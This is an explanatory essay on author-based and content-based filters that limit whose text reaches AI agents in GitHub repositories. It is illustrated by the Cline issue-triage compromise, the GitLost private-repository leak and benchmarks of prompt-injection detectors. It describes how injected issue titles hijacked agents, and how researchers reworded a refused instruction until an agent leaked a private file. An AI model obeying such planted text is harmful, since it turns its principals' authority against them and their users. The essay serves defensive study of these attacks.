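# Security filters that limit whom an AI agent hears, and what they cost outsiders

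## Why would anyone stop an AI agent from hearing strangers?

An AI agent is a system that reads material and takes actions on someone's behalf. It is built around a language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, connected to tools for tasks such as sending an email, labelling a complaint or changing a line of code. Much of what agents read comes from people their owners have never met. Security researchers have known since 2022 that a stranger can write text that takes over the system reading it, and nobody has found a complete fix. One defence is to show the agent only what trusted people wrote, which shuts out attackers along with everyone else the owners do not yet know.

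Open-source software is a good place to study the problem because its code is public, anyone may propose changes to it, and strangers constantly write to its projects. A hypothetical example is a small library that calendar apps use to work out when an event falls. Its repository, on the hosting site GitHub, holds the code along with the project's reports and discussions. A few people have write access, which lets them change the repository directly, and those among them who can accept other people's changes are the maintainers. Everyone else can contribute in two ways. They can open an issue, a public report or request, which GitHub's *Learning about issues* describes as a way to track "ideas, feedback, tasks, or bugs". Or they can send a pull request, a proposed change to the code, which a maintainer then merges or closes.

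Now suppose a dentist in Lisbon finds that her appointments jump by an hour whenever the clocks change. She traces the fault to the library and opens an issue. She has never written to the project before, and no one there knows her.

Her issue joins many others that need sorting. The work is dull, and the maintainers have given it to an agent. This is a very ordinary use of such automation. *Meet the Workflows* (2026), from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, describes issue sorting as the "hello world" of these agents, the exercise a beginner tries first. When a new issue arrives, the agent reads it, looks through the code and the other issues, posts a comment and attaches labels from a fixed list.

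The agent works for the maintainers, who are its principals, the people whose instructions it ought to follow. A third party is anyone else who writes to the agent or is affected by what it does. The dentist is a third party, and so is everyone who will miss a meeting if the clock fault stays, though most of them have never heard of the library. The dentist is also an outsider, because she has no recognised role in the project. If she offers a repair of her own, she will be a newcomer, an outsider trying to take part for the first time.

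### How a bug report turns into a command

The model receives the maintainers' instructions and the dentist's issue as text in a single stream. Suppose someone else opens an issue containing a sentence that tells the agent to mark every other report as a duplicate. Nothing identifies that sentence as material to sort and the maintainers' sentences as instructions, so the model may follow it. Text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of its principal's is called prompt injection.

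*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. SQL injection, an older flaw, looks similar: an attacker types a database command into a box on a web page meant for, say, a surname. Programmers solved it by passing the contents of the box to the database in a form that can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they predict each token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give their own instructions priority or by putting markers around untrusted text, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate instructions from data. David C thinks it quite possible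 that prompt injection will never go away entirely.

The dentist cannot change the library's code or relabel other people's issues. The agent may be able to, because the maintainers gave it some of their authority, and anyone who can talk the agent into acting can use that authority too. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" problem and can usually fix it, but David C worries that people will always be able to confuse a language model this way.

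How much this matters depends on what else the agent can reach. If it can only attach labels, the worst a hostile issue can do is make it attach the wrong ones. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three things that together make theft possible: private data, text from untrusted people, and some way of sending information out. A stranger can tell an agent that has all three to fetch a secret and post it to an address of the stranger's choosing. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, lists seventeen commercial products in which researchers had found this kind of hole by June 2025. The vendors fixed most of them promptly, usually by blocking the way out. GitHub explains that in a repository, the private data are secrets and credentials, the untrusted text is issues and comments on pull requests, and the way out is any web page or service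 the agent can contact, along with anything it can write.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule and widens the third item to cover any ability to change things. Under the rule, an agent that works without supervision should have at most two of the three until someone can reliably detect injections. The rule is meant to prevent only the worst outcomes, so an agent that follows it can still repeat a stranger's false claim in a reply. The calendar project could comply by keeping its credentials out of the agent's reach, having a maintainer approve each action before the agent takes it, or stopping the agent from reading what strangers write.

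The last option would understandably appeal to tired maintainers, because the agent keeps its powers and nobody has to watch it. Strangers can also use up computing time, since anyone can open an issue and trigger an agent run. GitHub's *Example*, a guide to automated upkeep, makes this point alongside the one about trust. Microsoft (2026) saw injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. It wants projects to treat issues as "hostile by default", which, taken literally, includes the dentist's issue.

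But an agent that sorts issues has to read strangers' messages. GitHub's lockdown mode stops an agent from seeing what people without write access have posted. In *Meet the Workflows*, GitHub (2026) also describes issue sorting in public repositories as "one of the rare cases" in which a maintainer might turn this setting off. GitHub therefore expects strangers' posts to stay hidden from most other agents in public repositories.

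### What happened to Cline

Cline is an open-source AI coding agent. Its makers count some five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a second agent to the repository to sort incoming issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the new agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands and fetch things from the web. Adnan Khan, an outside security researcher, found the flaw, and his *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Khan opened issues in a copy of the repository, with instructions in their titles, and the agent carried out the instructions in every test.

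Willison (2026) notes in *Clinejection* that the sorting agent did not hold the credentials for publishing Cline's software, which limited the direct damage a hostile issue could do. But other automation in the same repository did hold them, and an attacker who controlled the agent could use it to reach that automation. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to reach the computer of every developer who let Cline update itself.

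Someone appears to have taken that route on 28 January 2026. Bargury (2026) reconstructed the episode from public archives in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*. An account whose owner is unknown opened an issue with an instruction in the title, closed it about five minutes later and renamed it "user error". Nothing reached Cline's users for nearly three weeks.

On 17 February, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), which reproduces Cline's advisory, puts the upload at 3:26 in the morning, Pacific time. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as unfit for use at 11:30, about eight hours after the upload. Developers and their automated systems downloaded the bad version roughly 4,000 times, according to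 Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, on StepSecurity's blog. StepSecurity sells monitoring against this sort of attack, and its system had flagged the release within fourteen minutes.

The unauthorised version only added a step that installed OpenClaw, a popular AI agent that is not malicious. Likhith treats OpenClaw as a valuable foothold for an attacker because it has wide permissions and keeps running in the background. But Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), considers the overall impact low and points out that this installation did not start the background service. Cline's advisory also rates the severity as low. Plate seems to be right about the harm users actually suffered, but that reflects the intruder's restraint, since the intruder could have used the same stolen credential to deliver malware just as easily.

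Cline confirmed that the release used an exposed publishing credential. The claim that the thief got it through the issue-sorting agent is an inference from the timing and from the issue Bargury recovered. Khan, writing before the release, had noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds from 31 January onward and thought the agent "the most obvious path", but did not claim to know. *Incident 1680* in the AI Incident Database also uses the word "reportedly". The inference is still a good one, and whoever stole the credential, the agent had been open to anyone with an account for fifty days.

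### The warnings that went unanswered

For most of those fifty days Khan was trying to tell Cline about it. On 1 January he sent a private report through GitHub's form for security flaws and wrote to Cline's address for security reports. On 8 January he emailed a Cline developer, after another researcher had tried to help by raising it in Cline's chat room. On 18 January he sent the chief executive a direct message on X. On 7 February he emailed again and got a ticket number. By his account, that was the only reply he received before he published his findings on 9 February. The maintainers merged a fix about thirty minutes later.

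Cline made the repair thirty-nine days after the report. The hostile issue arrived on the twenty-seventh day, so if Cline had acted at almost any point in January, the attacker would have had no agent to command. Cline later wrote to Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

Khan spared Cline's own repository by testing on a copy, but the copy was public, and Bargury thinks the intruder probably found the method there. If so, Khan, an outsider trying to warn the project, unintentionally showed an attacker how to get in. That hardly excuses the project's silence, because once a working demonstration is public, a flaw gets more dangerous each day it stays open.

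A second warning came on 10 February, when Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working credentials for publishing Cline's software. He passed the information on, and Cline answered the next day that it had replaced all of its credentials. Its staff had deleted the wrong one, and the exposed credential stayed active until somebody used it on the 17th. "You were right," Cline then told Khan, and said it should have investigated more carefully. There was little reason to trust an unnamed person with stolen credentials, but the claim that they still worked was true.

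None of the accounts attributes any of this to a filter. Khan's messages went to people, mostly through channels meant for such reports, and the failure looks like an ordinary case of unread or neglected mail. The case is useful because Cline made both mistakes. It let an agent take instructions from anyone, and its staff did not answer the one stranger who could have spared them the consequences.

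### Two ways to screen what an agent reads

A project that wants to keep its agent and avoid an incident like Cline's in February can filter what the agent reads by author or by content. Filtering by author depends on who wrote or endorsed a message. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* defines "integrity levels" for this purpose, with merged changes at the top and blocked users at the bottom. Filtering by content depends on what the text looks like, and often uses a second model to detect injections. Such detectors miss some attacks and block some honest messages (false positives).

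Neither filtering by author nor classifying text is unusual. Meta suggests filtering by author for agents that change an organisation's internal code, and it also offers a text classifier, Prompt Guard. GitHub (2026) included integrity filtering when it released Agentic Workflows in public preview in June 2026.

A filter based on a person's record with the project can't distinguish the dentist from the account that attacked Cline, since neither has a record. A filter based on the text might let her through, but it might also let the attacker through. If the maintainers allow only insiders to reach the agent, her report of the clock fault waits until a human happens to read it, and so does anything someone like Khan might send the same way in the future. What do a project and the people who depend on it lose when its agent listens only to insiders? And what does the agent owe outsiders, if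 it can hear them without taking their orders?

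## How does a filter decide whose words reach the agent?

Anyone who sets up an agent has to decide who may start it, whose text it may read, and what it may do. These controls are easy to confuse. An agent that only a maintainer can start will still read strangers' comments if she asks it to summarise a long discussion they took part in, though she may assume that strangers cannot reach it. A stranger's issue can also start an agent that is not allowed to read the issue.

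Limits on what an agent may do apply no matter who wrote the text. In Agentic Workflows, maintainers list the permitted actions in advance, such as adding a label or posting a comment, and GitHub blocks everything else. The controls on who can start the agent and whose text it reads depend on who someone is, so they treat the dentist differently from the maintainers.

### Who may start the agent

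On GitHub, an agent usually runs as part of a workflow, a series of automated steps triggered by an event such as a new comment or a scheduled time. By default, everyone with write access can start workflows. In June 2026, GitHub let organisations restrict this by listing which users, roles and apps may start workflows and which kinds of event may trigger them (GitHub, 2026). A project can now let someone change its code without letting them start its workflows.

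Outsiders can cause some of these events. Anyone can open an issue, which is how strangers were able to start Cline's sorting agent. Starting an agent with a pull request is harder. A newcomer cannot write to the repository, so she changes her own copy, called a fork, and proposes the result. GitHub's *Triggers* explains that agentic workflows ignore pull requests from forks unless the maintainers name the forks they will accept. By default, then, an agent meant to review every pull request will review only those from people who already have write access.

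Anthropic makes a similar tool, which connects its coding agent, Claude Code, to GitHub. Someone writes "@claude" and a request in a comment, and Claude answers or changes the code. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, the tool makes two checks before Claude starts, and the run fails if either check fails. If an issue or a pull request started the run, the user who triggered it must have write access. For every kind of event, that user must also be human, unless the maintainers have listed the bot by name, because two bots could otherwise trigger each other endlessly.

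Maintainers can relax both checks. They can let in particular users who lack write access, or everybody, though Anthropic's *Security* page marks this option "RISKY" and reserves it for agents with very few permissions, such as one that only labels issues. The exception for bots is easier to get wrong because the tool does not check whether a permitted bot has write access. If the maintainers of a public repository permit all bots, a stranger can build one and use it to give Claude instructions.

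None of this affects what Claude reads once it is running. If a maintainer writes "@claude fix this" under the dentist's issue, the filter checks the maintainer, and Claude then reads the issue, as the maintainer wants. But Claude would also read a hostile issue, which may contain instructions that do not show on the page. Anthropic strips out several kinds of hidden text and warns that attackers may find new ones. It advises maintainers to check the raw text of outsiders' messages before asking Claude to deal with them, though doing so every time means taking back a good part of the work they gave the agent.

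### GitHub's levels

Integrity filtering does the checking for her before text reaches the agent. An agent in Agentic Workflows gets its material by calling tools with requests such as "list the open issues" or "read this pull request". The tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to other software, and a program called a gateway sits between them and the agent. When the agent asks for the open issues, the gateway receives the full list, works out a level for each issue, removes any below the minimum the maintainers have set, and passes on the rest.

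The model never receives the text of the removed issues, only a shorter list, so nothing in them can influence it. The gateway logs each removal with the author's name and role, and maintainers can read the log to find out whose issues their agent didn't receive.

GitHub defines five levels, from the most trusted to the least:

| Level | What belongs to it |
|---|---|
| merged | Pull requests that the project has merged, and changes already in its main code, whoever wrote them |
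| approved | Anything written by an owner, member or collaborator; pull requests from inside a public repository rather than from a fork; everything in a private repository; trusted bots |
| unapproved | Anything written by a contributor or first-time contributor |
| none | Anything written by anyone else |
| blocked | Anything written by an account on the maintainers' blocklist |

Maintainers choose one of the top four levels as the minimum, and the agent sees everything at that level or above. They can also raise or lower the level of individual messages and people with labels, emoji reactions and lists of trusted users. Nothing overrides the blocklist, so even an agent set to "none", which otherwise reads everybody, does not see messages from a blocked account.

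Unlike the levels below it, "merged" depends on whether a maintainer has accepted the text rather than on who wrote it. An agent set to "merged" will not read an owner's comment, which is only "approved", but it will read a stranger's fix once a maintainer has accepted it. GitHub Next recommends this setting for agents that review or reorganise code, which have little need to read discussion.

GitHub applies "approved" to a public repository unless its maintainers choose another level. It applies no filter to private repositories, which makes sense as long as only invited people can post there. But the filter uses the level of whoever posted a message, who may not have written it. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the email gets her level, and if a maintainer quotes the dentist in a comment, the dentist's words get the maintainer's level. This is an easy way to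 get an outsider heard, but a hostile email could get in the same way.

GitHub's advice about sorting issues is slightly inconsistent. Its reference guide suggests "unapproved", which admits contributors but excludes "anonymous or first-time interactions". Its FAQ tells maintainers to choose "none" if they want an agent to hear all users. For the calendar library, the choice determines whether the sorting agent can read the dentist's report, because of the role GitHub gives her.

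### Who counts as a contributor

GitHub attaches a role to the author of every issue, pull request and comment, and the gateway relies on this role. A member belongs to the organisation that owns the repository, and a collaborator has accepted an invitation to work on it. A contributor has committed changes to the repository before. A first-time contributor has never committed to this repository, and a "first-timer" has never committed to anything on GitHub. Someone with no association has the role "none", which is also the name of the lowest level that maintainers can choose.

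The dentist fits more than one of these descriptions, but GitHub would almost certainly give her role as "none". The definition of a first-time contributor seems to cover her because she has never committed to the library, but in practice that role is for people who have sent code. When GitHub introduced the "first-time contributor" badge, it put it on pull requests. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes fetching an issue by a user without write access, whose role GitHub gave as "none".

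She would also stay at the lowest level, because the role of contributor depends on code. She could file fifty accurate reports over ten years and still rank with an account opened this morning, while someone who had a single spelling correction to the library's instructions merged is a contributor. GitHub Next describes the lowest level as people "with no prior history", which is wrong about anyone like her.

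GitHub may also fail to report the roles for newcomers. LLVM, a large project that makes tools for compiling programs, tried to greet people automatically when they sent their first pull request, but the greeting did not work. LLVM's *[GitHub] Try a workaround to get the new contributor greeting to work* reports that the two newcomer roles "don't come through". The code editor Zed had the same trouble with a program that labels first contributions. In *First-contribution autolabeler*, Lena wrote that GitHub was returning "none" as the contributors' role, and suspected a bug on GitHub's side. Both projects worked around the problem by treating everyone without an established role as new.

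Neither project was using integrity filtering, but the filter depends on the same roles. A first pull request may well be ranked "none" instead of "unapproved", and an agent set to "unapproved" would miss it. Some newcomers rank that low even when GitHub reports their roles correctly. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the documentation for the gateway, puts first-timers, who are new to open source altogether, at "none", below an experienced programmer who is new to the calendar library.

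GitHub created the newcomer's badge to help maintainers notice and welcome new people. The filter uses the same information to decide whether to hide what they write from the agent.

### Deciding without reading

The levels rest on an older idea in computer security called decentralised information flow control. In such a system every piece of data carries a set of tags that record how far to trust it, and every program that reads data has a set of tags that it requires. The program may read an item only if the item carries all of them. If R is the set of tags the agent requires and I(x) is the set of tags on item x, the agent may read x only when

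R ⊆ I(x),

that is, when every tag in R is also in I(x).

GitHub's levels are cumulative, so an item at one level also carries the tags of the levels below it. An owner's comment carries "none", "unapproved" and "approved", while the dentist's carries only "none". An agent with the default setting requires all three tags, so it may read the owner's comment but not the dentist's. GitHub's *[integrity] DIFC Integrity-Filtered Events Report* (2026) shows tags of this kind on community issues that GitHub's own sorting agents repeatedly tried and failed to read.

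Sets of tags are useful when trust does not fall into a single order. If it did, GitHub could have numbered the levels and compared the numbers. A tag can name the repository it applies to, as in "approved:myorg/web-app", so a person trusted in one repository need not be trusted in another. GitHub Next also plans to cover other sources, including the chat service Slack and the task tracker Jira. It would be hard to say whether a colleague's Slack message outranks a contributor's GitHub comment, and sets make that ranking unnecessary.

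The model also lets an agent write to a place only if the agent has every trust tag that place carries. An agent that requires very little of what it reads has few tags, so it may not write to places that carry more. Maintainers who lower the minimum so that their agent can hear the dentist therefore give up some of what they could otherwise let it do. This restriction is sensible because the dentist's words may now have shaped whatever the agent writes.

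Two components apply the reading rule. The guard contains the GitHub-specific logic and tags each item based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has merged it. The reference monitor then compares the two sets and lets the item through or removes it. The monitor does not use the tags' meanings, so replacing "approved" everywhere with a random string of letters would not change the result.

The main attraction of filtering by author is that neither component has to interpret the message. A hostile issue may be in any language, have its instructions spread over several comments, or sound exactly like a real complaint, but it gets the same tags because they come from the author's record. An attacker has no model to persuade at this stage. The monitor can also stay small, which makes it easier to check for mistakes, and GitHub Next can add a new source by writing a guard for it without changing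 the monitor.

The dentist can't change the filter's decision by writing a better report either. Even if she described the fault perfectly, named the line of code that causes it and attached a test that proves it, her report would still carry only the tag "none".

A filter that ignores the text depends on having the right facts about the author. If someone steals a maintainer's account, the thief's comments are "approved", as GitHub Next acknowledges. The filter also works only on text that passes through it. Some workflows fetch material from GitHub in a preparatory step before the agent starts, and GitHub runs a separate filter on that step. This second filter applies the minimum level but not the blocklist, which the system works out only later. So if the minimum is "none", a blocked account's message can get into the preparatory step, and whether the agent sees it depends on what the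 step does with the material.

### Other filters that go by author

GitHub's earlier filter, lockdown mode, is simpler. It has no levels and hides what people without write access post in public repositories. GitHub offered it as protection against injection and against floods of spam, which could crowd out useful material or sway an agent by repetition. GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026) records that minimum levels replaced lockdown mode in Agentic Workflows in March 2026. Two days later, GitHub closed a gap in the replacement. Public repositories that used one login method had been exempt from the minimum, so their agents could still receive untrusted text.

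Lockdown mode is still available in GitHub's MCP server, the software that lets many kinds of agents read GitHub. The "approved" level filters authors by their relationship to the project, while lockdown mode filters them by whether they can change the code. For example, an employee of the company that owns a repository may be a member of the organisation without having write access to that repository. Lockdown mode would keep an agent from hearing her, even though the "approved" level would let her through.

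The type of content also affects whether the agent can tell that something was filtered. If it tries to read an issue or pull request by someone without write access, GitHub returns an error, which reveals that something is there. Comments and reviews by such people are left out of the results. An agent reading a discussion among two maintainers and nine users would see only the maintainers' comments, which might read oddly without the rest.

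The server has to look up who has write access on GitHub, and it may not have permission to do so. Classmethod's writer tried lockdown mode on two issues in a repository that belongs to GitHub, one by an outsider and the other apparently by someone with write access. The server refused to return either and gave the same error each time, apparently because the writer's credentials did not let it look up other people's permissions. The test therefore shows that the server hides everyone's issues when it cannot check write access, but not whether lockdown mode can tell insiders from outsiders. Hiding everything is the safer way to fail, though a maintainer who set up the credentials badly could end up with an agent that hears nobody in a public repository.

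Anthropic's tool filters comments by name. Maintainers of a public repository can list the users whose comments Claude receives. They can also list users to exclude, and this second list takes precedence if someone is on both. By default, Claude receives everyone's comments. This is nearly the reverse of GitHub's default, and it makes the check on who starts the agent the main barrier. A list of names takes more upkeep than a rule about roles, since someone has to remember to add each new person. But it can include the dentist, who has never written any code, without giving her any power over the repository.

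The same kind of filter exists outside software projects. OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's intruder installed on other people's machines, is meant to be a personal assistant that its owner reaches through chat services such as Telegram. Suppose the dentist, now the principal, uses it to answer messages at her practice, and a stranger with a toothache writes to it for the first time. With the setting that OpenClaw's *Pairing* describes, the agent sends the patient an eight-character code and does not process the message until the dentist approves the code.

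The patient is better off than the dentist was on GitHub, because the reply tells him that a filter stands between him and the agent. Once the dentist approves him as a sender, he won't need a new code for every message. But each code expires after an hour, and by default only three requests can wait on each chat service at once. The agent ignores further requests until one of those expires or the dentist approves it. If she spends the morning treating other patients, he may have to wait, and three persistent senders could keep the queue full.

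### Five messages about one fault

Suppose the owner of the calendar library hears about the clock fault, cannot reproduce it, and opens an issue to say so. Four accounts respond. A past contributor, who has no write access, comments that the fault began with a change made in March. A programmer who has worked on other projects but is new to this one sends a fix as a pull request from a fork. The dentist comments with the dates her appointments moved. An account on the blocklist posts an advertisement that contains an instruction for the agent.

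Nobody has raised or lowered any of these messages by hand. The table shows which of them an agent could read at each of GitHub's four minimum levels and in lockdown mode:

| Author | merged | approved (public default) | unapproved | none | Lockdown mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Past contributor | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| First pull request | Only once merged | Only once merged | Yes, if GitHub reports the role correctly | Yes | Only once she has write access |
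| Dentist | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Blocked account | No | No | No | No | No |

At the default setting, an agent asked what anyone knows about the fault reads only one message, in which the owner says she can't find it. The agent could reasonably suggest closing the issue, even though the cause, the repair and the evidence are all on the same website, in messages that the gateway has removed. Agents that only sort issues would do better at the "unapproved" setting, where they could read about the cause and probably the repair, but they would not learn when the fault occurs.

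The "merged" level hides even the owner's messages. If she accepts the newcomer's repair, that pull request becomes the only one of the five messages that an agent at this level can read.

Only "none" lets the dentist through, but it also lets through every hostile stranger the maintainers have not yet blocked. The blocklist contains account names, so the person behind the fifth message can get around it in a few minutes by opening a new account.

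## How much protection does filtering give, and would judging the text work better?

Opening a new account helps an attacker only if the agent reads messages from everyone. GitHub's default setting keeps a stranger from reaching the agent, however many accounts he opens or however often he rewords his message. A filter that judges the text can't guarantee this, because an attacker can keep trying until some wording gets through. An author filter would have kept the hostile issue from reaching Cline's agent.

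An attacker needs some status in the project to get past an author filter. If the filter is set to "unapproved", one accepted spelling correction may be enough. If it is set to "approved", someone in the project has to let the attacker in, or the attacker has to impersonate someone already in it. Both have happened in open source, though the best-known cases involved code, not agents.

### Attackers with good records

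xz Utils is a set of compression tools that comes with nearly every Linux system. In 2021 an account in the name of Jia Tan began sending it useful patches. Lasse Collin, who maintained the project more or less alone, had little time or energy for it, and other accounts, probably fake, complained about the slow pace and urged him to bring in help. By 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Two of them, in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor that would have let its owner run commands on many machines that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it that March after noticing that logins on a test machine took about half a second too long.

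GitHub's filter would have ranked Jia Tan's first messages at or near the bottom. As the account became more dangerous, the filter would have raised its messages to "approved" when it received write access and given its code the highest level, "merged".

Still, xz is a weaker objection to author filtering than it seems. Whoever was behind Jia Tan did more than two years of real maintenance to get that far, and very few people who plant instructions in issues will do the same. Someone with write access can also change the code without hijacking an agent. The agent is useful to a dishonest insider when it can do something the insider can't, such as reading another repository or publishing a release.

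An attacker can get past the filter faster by stealing a trusted account than by earning that trust. GitHub describes its users' credentials as an ongoing target in attacks on the software supply chain. The filter would still trust a stolen maintainer's account, so GitHub Next relies on a firewall and limits on the agent's actions to contain the damage.

An attacker may not need the account. In March 2021, somebody added two changes to the PHP programming language's code under the names of two of its developers, Rasmus Lerdorf and Nikita Popov. According to *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026), PHP's investigation pointed to the server that held the code, not to either man's account. On GitHub, a false name on a code change would not make anyone's comments more trusted, but an intruder who can write directly to a project's main code gets the highest level, "merged", without anyone's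 approval.

Trusted bots can also pass on strangers' words, as a maintainer does when she quotes one. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating the libraries a project uses, proposes each update in a pull request and often includes the library's release notes. GitHub trusts Dependabot by default, so the notes reach the agent as "approved". Anyone who publishes a library that the calendar project uses might therefore be able to address the project's agent without writing to the project.

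### Was the filter on in GitLost?

In July 2026 the security firm Noma showed that a public issue could make an agent in GitHub's Agentic Workflows publish the contents of a private repository, a flaw Noma called GitLost. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* explains that the agent started when someone assigned an issue to a person. It read the issue's title and text, could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and could reply in public. Noma's issue looked like a routine request from a colleague in sales. The agent answered it in full and included a file from the private repository. Noma said that an attacker only had to open an issue and wait.

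If a real outsider could do this at the default setting, the author filter would have failed at its main purpose. Most of the coverage does not discuss the filter, but mcp.directory's *GitLost* does, and it reproduces the settings from Noma's public test. Noma's part of the settings did not mention a minimum level. GitHub's software had added the filter automatically and left the system to fill in the level when the agent ran. mcp.directory concludes that the filter was on. Since Noma had not chosen a level, the system should have applied GitHub's public default, "approved".

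At that level, the gateway should have kept an outsider's issue from the agent, yet the agent read this one. Most likely, the filter did not treat Noma as an outsider. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Noma's researchers posted the issue and used their own repositories, not a real organisation's. If they posted it from an account that belonged to the project, the filter would have ranked the issue as "approved" and let it through, as its rules require. Reports of the test do not give the role of the account that posted the issue. Alternatively, the system may have filled in a lower level, or the workflow may have passed the issue's text to the agent without going through the gateway. The filter was apparently on, and nothing suggests that anyone overrode it, but the test does not establish whether it would have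 stopped a stranger.

An author filter could not have prevented the leak itself. GitHub Next explains that its system does not yet enforce secrecy rules, so it can't stop an agent from copying text from one repository into another. The filter also ranks everything in a private repository as "approved", so it would not have hidden the private file from the agent.

Several developers told Noma that it had caused the leak itself by giving the agent a credential that opened private repositories, against GitHub's advice. mcp.directory accepts this but suspects, probably rightly, that real organisations do the same because one broad credential is more convenient than many narrow ones. When The Next Web published *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not answered questions about the flaw or changed its documentation. Callahan's *GitLost* (2026) reports that GitHub later documented the risky arrangement, with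 advice that includes restricting whose messages an agent acts on.

GitLost is better evidence about safeguards that judge text. The model refused Noma's instruction at first, but the researchers then tried variations until one worked, according to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Rewording would not have helped them against a filter that had already excluded them as strangers.

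### How a detector learns the wrong cues

A detector is usually a small language model that its developers have trained on examples of attacks and of harmless messages. It gives each message x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, and the project blocks the message if

s(x) ≥ τ,

where τ is a threshold that the project can set. A lower threshold catches more attacks and blocks more honest people.

Training adjusts the model until its scores match the labels on the examples, which can happen without the model learning to detect what the writers wanted. If most of the attacks contain the word "ignore" and few of the harmless messages do, the model can label almost everything correctly by checking for that word, and training then does little to teach it anything harder.

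Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, express this in terms of information. They expect a model to rely on a surface feature φ(x) when

I(φ(x); z) ≫ I(intent(x); z),

where z is the label, "benign" or "attack", and I measures how far knowing one thing narrows down the other. This is a little too strong, since the label is supposed to depend on the writer's intent, and intent should therefore predict it very well. A surface feature only has to predict the label nearly as well and be easier to learn.

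Position was the feature with the largest effect in their experiments. They trained versions of two open models, Llama 3 and Mistral, with StruQ and SecAlign, two methods for making a model resist injection. They then gave each model pairs of harmless exam questions. After StruQ training, Llama 3 refused 6% of general-knowledge questions when they came first and 90% when they came second, compared with 4% in second place for the original Llama 3. In the training data, the hostile instruction often comes after the legitimate text, so the model had apparently learned to reject whatever comes late. These models answer questions themselves rather than filter messages for an agent, but an agent built on one of them might well ignore the second half of an honest report.

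For filters, the evidence is about trigger words. NotInject is a test made of harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. Li and colleagues ran five detectors on 113 of these prompts, each with three trigger words, and ran them again after taking the words out. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each detector blocked:

| Detector | With trigger words | Without them |
|---|---|---|
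| Prompt Guard 2 | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The words account for more than half of the errors by ProtectAI's detector. They account for almost none of the errors by Deepset's detector, which blocks nearly everything with or without them. Meta's detector, Prompt Guard 2, makes hardly any errors when the words are removed.

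Mistral, after SecAlign training, did even better on NotInject, refusing none of the 113 prompts with the trigger words still in them. But the same model refused 90% of general-knowledge questions when they came second in a pair. The NotInject result means that trigger words don't make the model refuse, and a project that relied on that result would have had no warning that a question's position does.

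The evidence that topic matters is weaker. The models did worse on science and mathematics questions after they were trained to resist injection, and Li and colleagues attribute this to the subjects being unfamiliar. But they did not compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have made the models worse at everything.

### An excellent detector that blocks a third of honest questions

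Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, tested detectors on a much larger collection of 35,000 main examples, slightly more than half of them attacks. They drew the examples from public datasets and added AI-written paraphrases. They used most of the examples to train three detectors of their own. One counts words and pairs of words, and the other two, DistilBERT and DeBERTa, are small language models. They also tested four detectors that anyone can download.

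The most useful part of the benchmark is a set of 1,472 harmless messages that discuss security, instructions or how AI systems behave. Shire and Kim took 872 from public collections of chatbot conversations and instructions, chosen by subject, and wrote the other 600 to be as confusing as possible. Two people independently labelled a sample of 200 messages as harmless or not, and disagreed on only one.

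DeBERTa scores 0.988 out of 1 on the usual measure, F1, which combines the share of attacks it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It blocks only 1.2% of ordinary harmless messages, but 31% of the harmless messages from the public collections and 48% of the ones that Shire and Kim wrote.

Raising the threshold did not solve this problem. In one training run, DeBERTa gave about a third of the harmless security messages a score of 0.9 or higher, well inside the range it gives to attacks. Shire and Kim tried every threshold from 0 to 1 in small steps, and none of their three detectors could keep an F1 score of 0.95 or above while blocking no more than 10% of the harmless messages from the public collections. DeBERTa came closest but still blocked about 23% on average.

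They also tried adding harmless messages that resemble attacks to the training data. This nearly eliminated errors on the messages they had written themselves, but many errors on the public messages remained, even with more examples. A developer who tested only on messages written in-house might therefore believe the problem was solved.

The detectors that a maintainer could download have the same problem. At its default setting, ProtectAI's detector caught 86% of the attacks in the ordinary test but blocked 22% of the harmless security messages. Prompt Guard 2 blocked only 15% of those messages, but it caught just 37% of the attacks. That low catch rate makes its good result on NotInject less impressive, because NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that let everything through would score perfectly.

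Shire and Kim also tested a simple list of suspicious phrases for comparison. The list caught less than 4% of the attacks but flagged 23% of the harmless security messages. Much of the trouble seems to be that attackers and people reporting attacks need the same security vocabulary.

### Whose messages get blocked by mistake

Shire and Kim designed these tests to provoke errors, so 31% is not a forecast for the issues in a real repository. Their ordinary harmless messages are also mostly AI-written paraphrases of things people ask chatbots, rather than bug reports. The tests are more useful for showing who is at risk.

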